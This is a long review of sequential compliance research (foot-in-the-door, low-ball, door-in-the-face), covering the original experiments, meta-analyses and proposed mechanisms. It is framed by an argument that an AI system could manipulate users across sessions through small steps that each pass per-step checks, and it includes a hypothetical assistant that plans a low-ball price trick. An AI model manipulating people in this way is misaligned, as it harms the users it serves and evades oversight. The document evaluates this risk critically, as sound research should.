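# Do Small Influences Compound? Foot-in-the-Door and Sequential Compliance Research

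## What the experiments measure and what it means for influence to compound

Sequential compliance research, a branch of social psychology, studies how one request affects a person's answer to the next. Compliance here means doing or agreeing to what someone asks, whatever one privately thinks of it. The field dates from *Compliance without pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966), which reported experiments where householders received a small request and then a much larger one days or weeks later. People often cite this work as evidence that many small, harmless-looking influences can add up to a large one. If that is right, an AI system that deals with the same person over many sessions could influence them greatly without any single step being objectionable.

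In a typical experiment, described in *Techniques of Social Influence* (Dolinski, 2016), a young man stopped passers-by in a city and asked the way to Zubrzyckiego Street. The city has no street of that name, so people thought for a moment and replied that they did not know. About 100 metres further on, a young woman with a large, heavy bag told them she wanted to visit a friend on the fifth floor and asked them to watch the bag for a few minutes. Of the people who had met the young man, 58% agreed, compared with 34% of those who had not. The first request took almost no effort and came from someone with no visible link to the woman.

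In most experiments in the field, the experimenters randomly choose who receives an earlier request. Everyone then receives the target request, whose acceptance rate the experiment measures. People who receive only the target request form the control group. Kilbourne and Kilbourne (1984), in *Norms of Social Conduct and the Foot-in-the-Door*, randomly divided 155 people into four groups. One group received only a small request, to wear a button with a slogan against littering. The control group received only a large one, to put up a sign with the same slogan. A third group received both in that order, and a fourth received both together with an excuse. Some experiments add a group that has contact with the requester but grants nothing, because people may be more willing to help someone they have already met.

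Participants must be assigned to groups at random, because people who grant small requests tend to be obliging in general. For the same reason, experimenters must also count the people who refuse the first request. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people grant the small request, that 30 of those 60 then grant the large one but would have done so anyway, and that the other 40 refuse both. The small request has had no effect, since 30% grant the large one whether or not the small one comes first. But an experimenter who counts only the 60 will report 50% compliance, against 30% in the control group. The example is realistic, as Dolinski notes that people who refuse the first request nearly always refuse the next one too.

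Some experiments record what people say they will do, and others record what they then do. The difference matters because people may not do what they said they would. *50 year review of the door in the face message strategy* (2025) separates the two measures, with 89 comparisons of verbal agreement and 53 of behaviour.

### Four techniques

*Foot-in-the-door* means making a small request first and a larger one later. In Dolinski's example, a wife gets her husband to agree to paint the hallway, then suggests they also remodel the bathroom, since there will be a mess anyway.

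*Low-ball* means getting someone to agree to an act on good terms and then making the terms worse. For example, a customer decides to buy a pair of shoes at 40% off, and then the shop assistant says that this pair is not in the sale. Low-ball differs from foot-in-the-door in that it involves only one act, here the purchase of the shoes.

*Door-in-the-face* means making a large request that the other person refuses, and then a smaller one. For example, someone asks a neighbour to look after a dog for a fortnight, and when the neighbour refuses, asks for just Saturday afternoon. This counts as door-in-the-face even if the person didn't plan it.

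*Gradual escalation* is a series of more than two steps, each slightly larger than the one before. For example, a manager asks an employee to stay fifteen minutes late, then an hour late some days afterward, then for a whole evening, and eventually to work the weekend.

Experiments with two requests do not test claims about long series of requests, but writers often treat gradual escalation as foot-in-the-door with extra steps. In a review of two-request experiments, Dolinski remarks that totalitarian regimes use foot-in-the-door extensively, since they seldom demand extremely immoral acts at the start and raise their demands over time. That may well be true of such regimes, but it is a claim about a long series of demands.

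### How to read the numbers

Researchers report the size of an effect in several ways. One is the correlation *r*, which here measures how closely receiving the earlier request is related to agreeing to the target request. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. For the passers-by with the bag, *r* is about .24 if the two groups were equal in size.

*A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect* (Rosenthal, 1982) proposed a way to turn *r* into percentages. If two groups are the same size and half of all the people agree, the agreement rate is 50 + 50*r* percent in one group and 50 − 50*r* percent in the other. An *r* of .30 then means 65% against 35%, and an *r* of .10 means 55% against 45%. For the same *r*, the gap is smaller when agreement is rare or nearly universal. If a tenth of all the people agree, an *r* of .10 means roughly 13% against 7%.

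The odds of agreeing are the share of people who agree divided by the share who do not. The *odds ratio* is one group's odds divided by another's, and 1 means no difference. In *To comply or not comply* (1975), 33.3% of the control group agreed to answer 30 survey questions, so the odds were 0.5. After a small earlier request, 51.9% agreed, so the odds were 1.08 and the odds ratio was about 2.2. After a large earlier request, only 21.9% agreed, for an odds ratio of about 0.56. A reader who knows the control group's rate can also convert an odds ratio back into a percentage. If 30% of the control group agree and the odds ratio is 1.5, about 39% of the other group agree.

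*Hedges' g* is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely people vary), corrected for small samples. It suits quantities such as money given or minutes worked. Statisticians can also estimate such a difference from yes-or-no answers by treating each answer as one side of a cut-off on a hidden scale of willingness. CRAN's *Converting Between r, d, and Odds Ratios*, a guide for users of the statistics language R, applies this method to salaries. About 42% of senior staff and 17.5% of other staff have a high salary, and from those shares alone the method estimates a gap of 0.73 standard deviations between the groups' salaries.

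The table compares the measures for two groups of equal size in which half of all participants agree. The values of *g* are approximate.

| *r* | Agree after earlier request | Agree in control group | Odds ratio | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| .10 | 55% | 45% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| .20 | 60% | 40% | 2.25 | 0.4 |
| .30 | 65% | 35% | 3.4 | 0.6 |

Whether such numbers are large depends on the comparison. Funder and Ozer (2019) give some familiar benchmarks in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*. The effect of antihistamines on a runny nose has an *r* of about .11, and height and weight correlate at .44 among American adults. The average published effect in social psychology is .21, which Funder and Ozer consider very likely too high because journals favor significant results.

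### Carry-over, persistence and compounding

The idea that small influences add up often combines claims about three different things. *Carry-over* is a change in the answer to a later request caused by an earlier one. *Persistence* is how long that change lasts. *Compounding* means that each further step adds to the shift that remains from earlier steps, so that many steps move a person further than one.

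An experiment with two requests can establish carry-over. If researchers randomly assign who receives the earlier request, and the difference between the groups is too large to attribute to chance, the earlier request caused it.

These experiments can also establish persistence, but only if the delay between requests varies. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) made the larger request to some people at once and to others two days later. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* instead compares experiments that used different delays, in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies. In either case, the evidence extends only to the longest delay tested. Dolinski points out that people hear dozens of other requests in the days between the two, and that they grant some and refuse others. An effect that lasts a fortnight has therefore survived a good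 deal of ordinary interference, although perhaps not a determined effort to undo it.

This design cannot measure compounding, however large the sample. Suppose 30% of the control group agree to the target request, compared with 40% of people who first received one small request. After ten small requests, the rate might still be almost anything. It might rise to 90%, stay at 40% if only the first request has an effect, or fall to 20% if people become irritated. Measuring compounding requires groups that receive different numbers of small requests before the same target request.

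To show that influence compounds, an experiment has to find that a series of requests produces more compliance than a single earlier request. If a ten-step series is compared only with a control group that received no earlier request, the first step may have produced the whole difference. Refusals also become a bigger problem as the series gets longer. The analysis has to include everyone who started, because people drop out along the way and those left at the tenth step are the most obliging of the original group.

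### The argument from small steps to AI systems

The reasoning that leads from these experiments to AI systems has five premises:

1. Granting a small request raises the chance that a person will grant a larger one.
2. Further steps add to the shift.
3. The shift lasts, and opposing effects do not cancel it.
4. AI systems produce such shifts in people.
5. Every step can pass a per-step test while the sequence as a whole is manipulative. A per-step test is a check that judges each message or request alone, without the history before it.

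Therefore, the argument concludes, per-step tests cannot show that a system does not manipulate.

Strictly speaking, the fifth premise is enough for the conclusion, since one manipulative sequence whose steps all pass would prove that per-step tests can't guarantee a sequence is free of manipulation. The other four premises bear on whether this gap is worth worrying about. If shifts fade overnight, or stop growing after the first step, a system could pass every per-step test and still influence people very little.

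Support for premise 1 would come from many randomised experiments that count everyone who started, pooled with unpublished studies. Some of the requests should require real time or money. The experiments must also be able to detect the opposite result, because people may feel they have done their share after a small good deed. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* reports such a test, in which researchers offered people a blood donation badge and then asked them to volunteer some time at an event promoting donation.

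Evidence for premise 2 would have to come from experiments with several earlier steps, for the reasons given above, and general arguments about small effects can't replace it. Funder and Ozer give the example of baseball, where batting skill has very little effect on a single turn at bat but a large effect over a season of about 550. The rules of baseball add up a player's hits, but nothing comparable guarantees that shifts in a person's willingness will accumulate, and Funder and Ozer accept that some repeated effects level off or reverse. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues treat accumulation as an assumption that researchers should state openly and test in studies designed for the purpose.

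Testing premise 3 requires taking measurements some time after the last step and looking for mechanisms that counteract the effect. Possible mechanisms include reactance, the resistance that arises when people feel their freedom to choose is under pressure, and moral licensing, which means behaving worse after a good act, as if it had earned permission. People may also habituate, so that a repeated stimulus has less effect each time, or drift back to where they began, as they often do in their general happiness after a change in circumstances. Anvari and colleagues argue that anyone who claims an effect will grow should explain why the opposing mechanisms are absent or weaker. The timing of the steps also matters. A shift that lasts two days can build up if requests come daily, but it will be gone before the next request if they come monthly.

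Evidence for premise 4 would come from experiments in which an AI system makes the requests and a control group receives only the target request from the same system. An experiment in which a chatbot changes people's minds in one conversation shows that it can persuade, but not that an earlier request affects the response to a later one. To test the argument as people usually make it, the experiments would also have to run over several sessions and record what people did afterwards.

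Premise 5 needs a different kind of evidence because it is about tests rather than people. Researchers would first have to define manipulation. Judges could then use that definition to pick out manipulative conversations after reading them in full, while a per-step test checked the same conversations one message at a time. The premise holds if some of the manipulative conversations pass at every step. It would help to include harmless conversations too, since judges who call every long conversation manipulative would make any per-step test seem to miss manipulation. The shoe shop example suggests how a manipulative conversation could pass every step. Quoting a low price is unobjectionable on its own, and so is correcting a mistake about a price. Only someone who sees both messages can detect the trick, and they may also need to know that the assistant planned the correction before quoting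 the low price.

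## The foot-in-the-door effect and its size

Premise 1 is that granting a small request makes a person more likely to grant a larger one. Freedman and Fraser tested this in two experiments in Palo Alto, California, and other researchers have since run many more. Several meta-analyses of these experiments support the premise for requests to help other people or a good cause. When about half of all participants agree to the larger request, the typical gap between those who first received a small request and those who did not is around 20 percentage points. But the effect varies a great deal, and in some settings it is probably absent or reversed.

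### The household inventory and the lawn sign

In the first experiment, a man telephoned women listed in the Palo Alto directory and said he was calling from the California Consumers' Group. He asked one group whether they would answer some questions about the household soaps they used, and then questioned everyone who agreed. He asked a second group the same thing, but told those who agreed that he was only lining up respondents and would contact them if needed. He only described the organisation and its survey to a third group. Three days later, all of these women received another call with the target request, which was to let five or six men into their home for two hours to count and classify the household products. The control group received only this second call.

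For the second experiment, Freedman and Fraser picked every third or fourth home along the blocks of several neighbourhoods. They asked some residents to put a three-inch sign about safe driving in a window of their home or car, and others to put up a small sign that read "Keep California Beautiful". They asked a third set of residents to sign a petition to California's senators, either for laws to promote safe driving or for laws to keep the state beautiful. Two weeks later, researchers who did not know which request each household had received asked for permission to put a safe-driving sign in the front yard for seven to ten days. The sign was huge and badly lettered, and it would have hidden most of the front of the house. Again, a control group received only the target request.

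| Experiment | Earlier contact | People | Agreed to target request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household inventory | Survey request, then the questions | 36 | 52.8% |
| Household inventory | Survey request, no questions | 36 | 33.3% |
| Household inventory | Description of the organisation | 36 | 27.8% |
| Household inventory | None (control group) | 36 | 22.2% |
| Lawn sign | Small safe-driving sign | 25 | 76.0% |
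| Lawn sign | Safe-driving petition | 23 | 47.8% |
| Lawn sign | Small "Keep California Beautiful" sign | 21 | 47.6% |
| Lawn sign | "Keep California Beautiful" petition | 19 | 47.4% |
| Lawn sign | None (control group) | 24 | 16.7% |

In the inventory experiment, 19 of the 36 women in the first group agreed to the men's visit, compared with 8 of the 36 in the control group, an odds ratio of about 3.9. Familiarity with the caller is unlikely to explain this, since only 10 women agreed in the third group, who had merely heard about the organisation. It is less clear whether agreeing to a small request has an effect if the person never carries it out. In the group that agreed to a survey but never received the questions, 12 women accepted the visit, four more than in the control group, and a difference that small could easily arise by chance.

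In the lawn sign experiment, people agreed far more often after any of the four small requests. Even a petition on a different subject nearly tripled the rate. Agreement was highest when both requests involved displaying a sign about safe driving. Rates in the other three groups were within half a percentage point of each other, so matching only the subject or only the type of task made no visible difference.

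### Why the people who refused belong in the count

Only about two thirds of the women asked to take the survey agreed to answer questions, and none of those who refused later accepted the visit. Freedman and Fraser counted all 36 women in each group, including those who refused, because leaving them out would have inflated the comparison.

Suppose they had counted only the women who granted the first request. There were about 24 of these in the first group, and 19 of them accepted the visit, a rate of 79%. Setting this against the control group's 22% would give a gap of 57 points. But the control group also contains women who would have refused a survey. Because chance decided who went into which group, they should make up about a third of it, or 12 women. If these 12 would also have refused the visit, all 8 acceptances in the control group came from the other 24 women, a rate of 33%. So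 among women willing to answer a survey, the fair comparison is 79% against 33%, a gap of 46 points. (This assumes that the survey request had no effect on the women who turned it down.)

Including the women who refused the small request reduces the gap to 31 points. This figure measures how making a small request first affects compliance, whether or not people grant it. Anyone predicting the technique's results needs this figure, since a requester can't choose who will say yes.

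The same calculation is impossible for the lawn sign. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a post for psychology teachers, notes that the 1966 paper never gives the share of residents who granted the small request. The paper reports only that the four groups did not differ much. Some textbooks and other secondary sources say that nearly everyone agreed, but Macmillan Learning found no basis for this in the paper. Strictly speaking, then, the experiment shows the effect of residents receiving a small request, whether or not they granted it. The results still allow a guess. If nobody who refused the small sign later accepted the large one, as in the inventory experiment, at least 76% of the first group must have granted the small request, and the rates in the other groups cannot have been much lower.

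### Weaknesses of the original experiments

The groups were small, so the estimates are imprecise. In the inventory experiment, the 31-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 21 points, so the data are compatible with a true gap anywhere from about 10 to 50 points. In the lawn sign experiment, four of the 24 people in the control group agreed, and two more acceptances would have raised the rate from 17% to 25%.

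In the lawn-sign experiment, Freedman and Fraser assigned whole blocks to each request, so neighbours received the same one. People on the same block tend to be similar in income and age, and perhaps in how they feel about large signs. The experiment therefore provides less independent information than 112 separately assigned households would, and its margins of error are wider than the usual formulas give.

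In the inventory experiment, the caller knew which group each woman was in and could have been more persuasive with some than with others, even without meaning to. The researchers who asked about the lawn sign did not know who was in which group, so the second experiment is stronger in this respect. Freedman and Fraser also later added the group that only heard about the organisation, so comparing it with the other groups assumes that nothing relevant changed in the meantime.

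Few people oppose safe driving or a beautiful California, so agreeing to the small requests did not require anyone to act against their convictions. The large sign was a nuisance, but residents already accepted its message. The results are evidence that a small request can get people to do more for a cause they have nothing against, but much weaker evidence that it can get them to do something they would object to.

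### What the meta-analyses found

Other researchers soon obtained the effect with different requests. Pliner, Hart and colleagues (1974) handed out stickers about caring for people with cancer, which nobody refused to wear. The next day, those people gave more to a cancer collection than others did. Reingen (1978) found that students were more willing to donate to a heart disease charity if they had just answered a few questions about it. Hornik and Zaig (1991) found that people in telephone surveys were more willing to answer questions on subjects such as income or pornographic films after answering less intrusive personal ones. The increase was in double digits.

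Beaman, Cole and colleagues (1983) pooled more studies than DeJong's earlier review. They found that neither the time between the requests nor the difficulty of the first request mattered much. They also found less support than DeJong did for the usual explanation, that people who grant a small request come to see themselves as helpful.

A year later, in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon estimated the effect at *r* = .17, which they described as small even under optimal conditions. If half of all participants agree, this corresponds to agreement rates of about 58% among people who received the first request and 42% among those who did not. The effect required a prosocial topic, meaning a request that benefits other people or a good cause, and it depended on whether the requester offered an incentive for the first act. A first request that took more effort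 did not produce a larger effect.

Fern, Monroe and Avila (1986) confirmed that the time between requests and the difficulty of the first one make little difference. They added that the technique works whether one person makes both requests or two people make one each. In the lawn sign experiment, two researchers with no apparent connection to each other made the requests.

Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, reviewed the individual studies alongside several meta-analyses. He argued that several psychological processes operate at once, some raising compliance and others lowering it, and that the balance between them explains why some experiments produce the effect and others don't. Contrary to the earlier reviews, he found that larger first requests tend to have more effect than smaller ones. This matters for the idea that harmless-looking steps can move people,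 because if Burger is right, the requests that look most harmless tend to have the least effect on later compliance.

Pascual and Guéguen (2005) compared the technique with door-in-the-face, and their results again supported a foot-in-the-door effect. The most recent estimate comes from Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*. They collected various experiments on how one moral act affects the next, including 37 effects from foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests. Those effects averaged a Hedges' *g* of 0.44 in the direction of consistency, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.59. (They print it as −0.44 because they use positive numbers for worse behavior after a good act.) In studies from other literatures where people could follow one good act with another, the average was close to zero.

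These estimates are closer than they look. A *g* of 0.44 is equivalent to an *r* of about .21, or agreement rates of roughly 61% and 39%. The gap is about 21 points, compared with 17 for the 1984 estimate. Dillard and colleagues called their effect small, whereas Ferguson and colleagues placed theirs slightly above the middle of the range of effects in social psychology, largely because the two groups used different benchmarks.

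The choice of studies probably explains some of the remaining gap. Ferguson and colleagues left out requests without moral content, such as market research requests, where the effect may be weaker. They also required both acts to occur in the same session, which would exclude both of the 1966 experiments. Finally, they counted a study as foot-in-the-door only if its authors described it that way. A researcher who made a small request and then found less compliance might have described the study differently or not published it.

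The restriction to prosocial requests has some direct support. Reingen and Kernan (1979) tried the technique in a field experiment with a commercial request for information, and compliance did not differ significantly from that of the control group. However, a prosocial topic may not be strictly necessary. Hornik and Zaig's sensitive survey questions had no obvious charitable purpose, and it is debatable whether the household inventory, which involved helping a consumer group classify soap, counts as a good cause.

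The original experiments found unusually large effects by any of these measures. The *r* is about .32 for the inventory and about .59 for the small safe-driving sign, compared with averages of around .2. Someone who knows only the jump from 17% to 76% will greatly overestimate how well the technique usually works.

### Studies that may be missing

An average of published studies will be too high if researchers tend not to publish weak or null results. The foot-in-the-door literature is vulnerable to this because its studies are small. Half of the effects in the prosocial set come from samples of 74 people or fewer. An experiment with 37 people in each of two groups has only about an even chance of detecting a true effect of 0.44 at the usual significance level. Even if the effect were the same everywhere, about half of such experiments should fail to find it, so a published record in which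 nearly all of them succeeded would be reason to suspect that failures had gone unpublished.

Ferguson and colleagues looked for signs of missing studies in several ways. They plotted the effects against their precision, and the plot showed both significant and non-significant results, as one would hope. They also used PET-PEESE, which tests whether smaller studies report larger effects, as they would if small studies were published only when their results were striking. They found no such pattern in the prosocial foot-in-the-door studies, but the estimate was very imprecise because there were so few effects.

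The third method, a selection model, estimates how much more likely significant results are to appear and adjusts the average to account for this. The model fitted the data better when it allowed for missing studies. But the adjusted average was 0.47, slightly higher than the original 0.44, and correcting for missing null results normally lowers an estimate. The result suggests that something may be wrong with the sample, but it is not much of a guide to the true size of the effect. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that they could not rule out an overestimate and advise researchers to treat all their averages as upper limits.

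A more basic reason for caution is that the meta-analysis may be missing unpublished results. Ferguson and colleagues asked other researchers for unpublished data and obtained 58 effects, but none came from foot-in-the-door studies. Records of failed experiments from the 1970s are hard to find. Ferguson and colleagues also suggest that researchers in those years may have found the opposite effect and not published it because it did not fit with the rest of the literature. If another 37 effects averaging zero went unpublished, and each counted as much as a published one, the average would drop from 0.44 to 0.22. That would still be a real effect, with about 55% agreeing compared with 45%.

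### How often the effect would vanish or reverse

*Tau*, the estimated standard deviation of the true effects, is more useful to a requester than the average for judging what will happen in a particular setting. It measures how much the effect would still differ between studies if every study were large enough to eliminate chance. Ferguson and colleagues estimated a *tau* of 0.35 for the prosocial foot-in-the-door studies, which is nearly as large as the average effect.

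The table shows how many settings would fall into each range of effects if the true effects were normally distributed with a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.35. It also converts the effects into agreement rates for a target request that 30% of the control group would grant. These figures are calculated from the published average and *tau*, not observed.

| True effect (*g*) | Share of settings | Agreement after a small request |
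|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 10% | Less than 30% |
| 0 to 0.2 | 14% | 30% to 38% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 32% | 38% to 52% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 28% | 52% to 65% |
| Above 0.8 | 15% | More than 65% |

Making the small request first would reduce compliance in about one setting in ten. The effect would be below 0.1, and so negligible or reversed, in about one setting in six. It would be above 0.8, which is large by the standards of social psychology, in about one setting in seven.

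The calculation is rough. *Tau* is hard to estimate from 37 effects, and a second statistical model in the same meta-analysis gave a mean of 0.43 and a *tau* of 0.40. With those values, the effect would be below zero in about one setting in seven. Part of the variation may also reflect how well researchers ran their experiments, in which case real settings differ less than the table implies. If missing studies have inflated the average, reversals are more common. With a mean of 0.22 and the same *tau*, the effect would be below zero in about a quarter of settings.

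Premise 1 therefore holds on average but not for every pair of requests, and the argument from small steps sometimes depends on it holding for nearly every pair. A long sequence passes through many different situations, so in a plan of ten steps, each meant to make the next easier, some will probably do nothing or backfire, and researchers can't predict well which ones. Paying people for the first act is one of the better-documented conditions that weaken the effect, but it can't account for most of the variation.

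### The repetition in Poland and Ukraine

In *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020) report repeating the household inventory experiment as closely as possible in Poland and Ukraine, in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003 the small request increased compliance in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013 it had no significant effect in either country, and people had become less willing to comply in general. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski also point out that nobody has since obtained an effect as large as the original ones.

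These results could mean that the foot-in-the-door effect has faded or, more simply, that almost everyone now refuses the target request, which would make any effect hard to detect. As Macmillan Learning remarks, few people today would let a group of strange men search their home for two hours because of a phone call. If only 3% of a control group accepted the visit, the odds ratio of 3.9 from the original experiment would raise the rate to about 11%. In groups of 36 people, that is about one acceptance against four, and no statistical test could reliably tell such a difference from chance.

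Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski attribute the results to the procedure's high ecological validity, meaning its closeness to real life. On this view, whether people agree to let someone into their home depends on how people in that place and time feel about strangers, surveys and telephone calls, so the outcome changes when those attitudes do.

The wider literature also provides evidence against a general decline. Ferguson and colleagues found no relation between publication year and effect size among prosocial foot-in-the-door studies from 1972 to 2018. Half of these effects date from 2006 or later, so the comparison includes recent data. But *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* notes that some newer studies have not reproduced the effect, including in blood donation, where others had found it.

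The replication is therefore a good reason to doubt that the Palo Alto numbers would hold elsewhere, but a weaker reason to doubt premise 1, because it tested only one pair of requests, which is now outdated.

### How long the effect lasts

The lawn sign experiment is still among the best evidence that a small request can have a lasting effect, since two weeks passed before the target request. Nearly half of the people in the petition groups agreed to the large sign, even though the petitions left nothing in the home as a reminder. People with a small sign in their window did have a daily reminder, which could have helped produce the 76% agreement in the safe-driving sign group.

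Taken at face value, these results rule out very rapid decay. In the three groups other than the one with the small safe-driving sign, agreement was about 31 percentage points above the control group after two weeks. If the effect had halved every week, it would have started at 124 points, which is impossible. The experiment is too small to be strong evidence by itself, but other experiments also found effects after a week or more. Schwarzwald, Bizman and Raz (1983) asked people to sign a petition for funding a disabled people's social club, and two weeks later the people they had approached were more likely to donate money. Dillard (1990) asked people to help address envelopes for an environmental organisation. One to three weeks later, those who had helped were more willing than a control group to spend several hours building a hiking trail.

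The three meta-analyses from the 1980s agree that the delay between the two requests matters little, and Dillard and colleagues found no relationship between delay and the size of the effect. This evidence is weaker than it may seem because it comes from comparing different experiments. Researchers who wait two weeks may also choose different requests, causes and participants from those who ask again immediately. If the delayed experiments used more effective requests, the comparison could hide a real decline in the effect with delay.

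Ferguson and colleagues included only studies in which both acts took place in one session, so their estimate can't settle the matter. They excluded studies with a delay because other good or bad deeds in the meantime could contaminate the results. This seems too cautious for experiments with random assignment, since such deeds also occur in the control group and so add noise without favouring either side. Studies with a delay are more relevant to the argument from small steps.

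Chartrand and colleagues varied the delay between requests within a single experiment, which avoided the problem of comparing different experiments. They also varied whether the same person or someone new made the larger request. Compliance was higher than in the control group except when the same person made the second request immediately. In that condition, people were less likely to agree than if they had never received the first request. Waiting two days or having someone new make the second request prevented this drop.

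The backlash doesn't always occur. Reingen's students gave more readily within a single conversation, and the average effect in same-session studies is clearly positive. But the backlash does mean a longer gap can make the technique work better. People may resent a second demand from someone they have just helped, and two days later the resentment may have gone while the effect of having helped remains. None of these experiments waited longer than three weeks, so they don't show whether the effect would survive a gap of several months.

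## Why one agreement affects the next

Knowing why the foot-in-the-door effect occurs would help predict how people would respond to a third or tenth request. If granting a small request changes how people see themselves, granting more might strengthen the change. If it only teaches people that helping is less trouble than they feared, they have little left to learn after the first few times.

Burger thinks six processes combine to raise or lower compliance: self-perception, the wish to be consistent, commitment, conformity, attributions (people's beliefs about what caused a behaviour) and reactance. An account with this many processes can fit almost any result after the fact, so the most useful experiments isolate one of them.

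### Self-perception

The usual explanation comes from Freedman and Fraser, and the psychologist Daryl Bem developed it into a general theory in 1967 and 1972. Bem argued that people often work out their own attitudes from what they do, as an observer would. In Dolinski's example, a man says his wife probably likes soap operas, since she watches them all the time. The wife may reason the same way about herself. She first considers outside causes, such as a friend who makes her watch or a television with only one channel, and if she finds none, she concludes that she likes soap operas.

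Someone who grants a small request without pay or pressure has no outside reason for agreeing. They may decide that they are "the kind of person who does this sort of thing", as Freedman and Fraser put it, and agreeing to a larger request then fits their new self-image.

If this is right, an obvious outside reason for granting the first request should remove the effect. Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir (1979) tested this by telephoning people to ask for a five-minute conversation about pedestrian safety and offering half of them $1.50. Two days later, another caller asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. Of the people who had talked without payment, 64.3% agreed, compared with 45% of the control group and 33.3% of those who had received money.

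The paid group agreed less often than self-perception theory would predict. If payment only prevented a change in self-image, they should have agreed about as often as the control group. Chance might explain the difference, but people who had just earned $1.50 for five minutes may also have been unwilling to give 25 minutes without pay.

Uranowitz (1975) varied the reason for the request instead. A man in a supermarket asked women to watch his shopping bag while he looked for something. He told some that he had lost his wallet, which is a good reason to ask for help, and others that he had lost a one-dollar bill. He came back, said he had found it and thanked them. Soon afterwards, each woman saw a parcel fall out of another person's bag. Of the women who had helped because of the dollar, 80% told the owner, compared with 45% of those who had helped because of the wallet and 35% of a control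 group. Both groups of helpers had done the same favour and received the same thanks, so a good mood can't easily explain the 35-point gap. However, nobody asked the women to speak up about the parcel, so the experiment measured unprompted help rather than compliance.

Self-perception should also work in reverse, since people who refuse a request might conclude that they are not helpful people. In *To comply or not comply*, Snyder and Cunningham asked 30 people to answer 8 survey questions and 32 others to answer 50, expecting everyone to refuse the larger request. They then asked for answers to 30 questions on behalf of a different organisation. Agreement was 21.9% after the large request, against 33.3% in the control group. The difference fits the theory, but it amounts to about four people in a group of 32 and could easily be due to chance. Agreement after the small request was reported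 as 51.9%, but no whole number of people out of 30 gives that percentage. Since 14 out of 27 does, Snyder and Cunningham probably left three people out. If those three would have refused, the rate was 47%.

Trying to help can make people more likely to agree to a later request, even if the attempt fails. In Dolinski's study, a young man asked passers-by about a street that did not exist. They could not help him, yet they agreed to watch a heavy bag more often than the control group did. They could have inferred from trying that they were willing to help. This result is harder to reconcile with Crano and Sivacek's (1982) proposal that thanks and smiles reward people for helping and so encourage them to do it again, although the young man may have thanked people for trying.

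### Looking for the change in self-image

These experiments show when the effect appears, but did not measure what people thought of themselves. Dolinski describes others that did. Dillard found that people who had addressed envelopes for an environmental organisation had more favourable attitudes towards protecting the environment. But Dillard measured attitudes in one set of people and compliance in another, so the experiment can't show whether the people whose attitudes changed were the ones who later complied.

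Gorassini and Olson (1995) measured both self-perception and compliance in the same people. Participants first spent five to ten minutes helping to prepare an experiment, then rated their own altruism, and were finally asked to take part in a time-consuming study. As a group, they rated themselves as more altruistic than the control group did and were more likely to agree. However, those who had come to see themselves as altruists complied no more often than the control group, and the extra compliance came from the other participants.

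In *People in a freezer*, Dolinski (2009) knew of only one experiment, by Burger and Caldwell (2003), that had found the whole sequence, in which agreeing to one request changes how people see themselves and this makes them more likely to agree to the next. While an experimenter was out of the room, someone posing as a fellow participant asked people to write and sign a short statement in support of the homeless. The participants then rated their own altruism. Several days later, a caller asked them to join a campaign to help the homeless. People who had written the statement saw themselves as more altruistic, and those who saw themselves this way were more likely to agree to the second request.

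Dolinski suspects that the questionnaire itself may have caused the change by making people think about their character. The link between self-image and compliance is also weaker evidence than the difference between the groups, because experimenters can randomly assign people to write a statement but not to feel altruistic. People who already thought of themselves as altruists may have been more willing to help from the start. Given such results, the doubts about self-perception in Beaman and colleagues' meta-analysis seem reasonable.

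### The other requests in a person's week

In the studies that Beaman and colleagues pooled, the two requests were 4.4 days apart on average. To find out what else happens in that time, Dolinski had twelve female students in Warsaw keep a four-day diary of every request they received, from telling the time to lending money. They recorded an average of 9.3 requests a day and granted 76%. Six women and six men then spent three days sending a text message after each request. They averaged 11.8 requests a day and granted 62%.

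At these rates, people receive 40 to 50 other requests between the experimenters' first request and the second. They refuse 10 to 20 of them and grant about 30. If each answer changed a person's self-image, it would swing back and forth several times a day, but research finds that self-image is fairly stable. It is also unclear why one favour on top of 30 others should raise compliance by 20 percentage points. The samples are tiny, but the objection would hold even if people received half as many requests.

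The objection challenges the idea that a single small favour lastingly changes self-image. It does not cast doubt on the foot-in-the-door effect itself, since the control group receives other requests too. Dolinski notes that the effect was strong in the lawn sign experiment even when the requests had little in common, which counts against the possible reply that the first request matters because it resembles the second. Also, during those four days, nine of the twelve students who kept diaries were asked to fill in a questionnaire or survey, and many foot-in-the-door experiments use such requests.

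Dolinski later suggested a different version of the theory, in which people grant easy requests automatically, without asking themselves why. They remember an earlier request only when a harder one makes them hesitate, and then conclude that they are the sort of person who agrees. This avoids the problem of a constantly changing self-image. But people would still have to remember the experimenters' request rather than one of the many others. The obvious reason they would is similarity between the requests, which Dolinski had already argued cannot explain the effect.

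If the revised theory is correct, the effect of a series of requests depends on people remembering the earlier ones. A tenth request might remind people of the previous nine, which would give them more reason to think of themselves as helpful but also make them more likely to notice that someone keeps asking for more.

### Consistency and commitment

Robert Cialdini offers a simpler explanation that doesn't require people's self-image to change. People like to act consistently, so when they face a difficult request, they consider what they did in similar situations. Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) tested this by first measuring how much participants cared about being consistent. They then telephoned some participants to ask three questions about television programmes, before asking everyone to complete a 50-item questionnaire. Dolinski reports the results.

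| Preference for consistency | Agreed after small request | Agreed in control group |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 68% (45 of 66) | 71% (49 of 69) |
| High | 66% (33 of 50) | 50% (27 of 54) |

The small request raised compliance only among people who valued consistency. However, the 16-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 19 points, so chance could have produced it. People who valued consistency were less compliant to begin with, and the small request only brought them to the level of everyone else.

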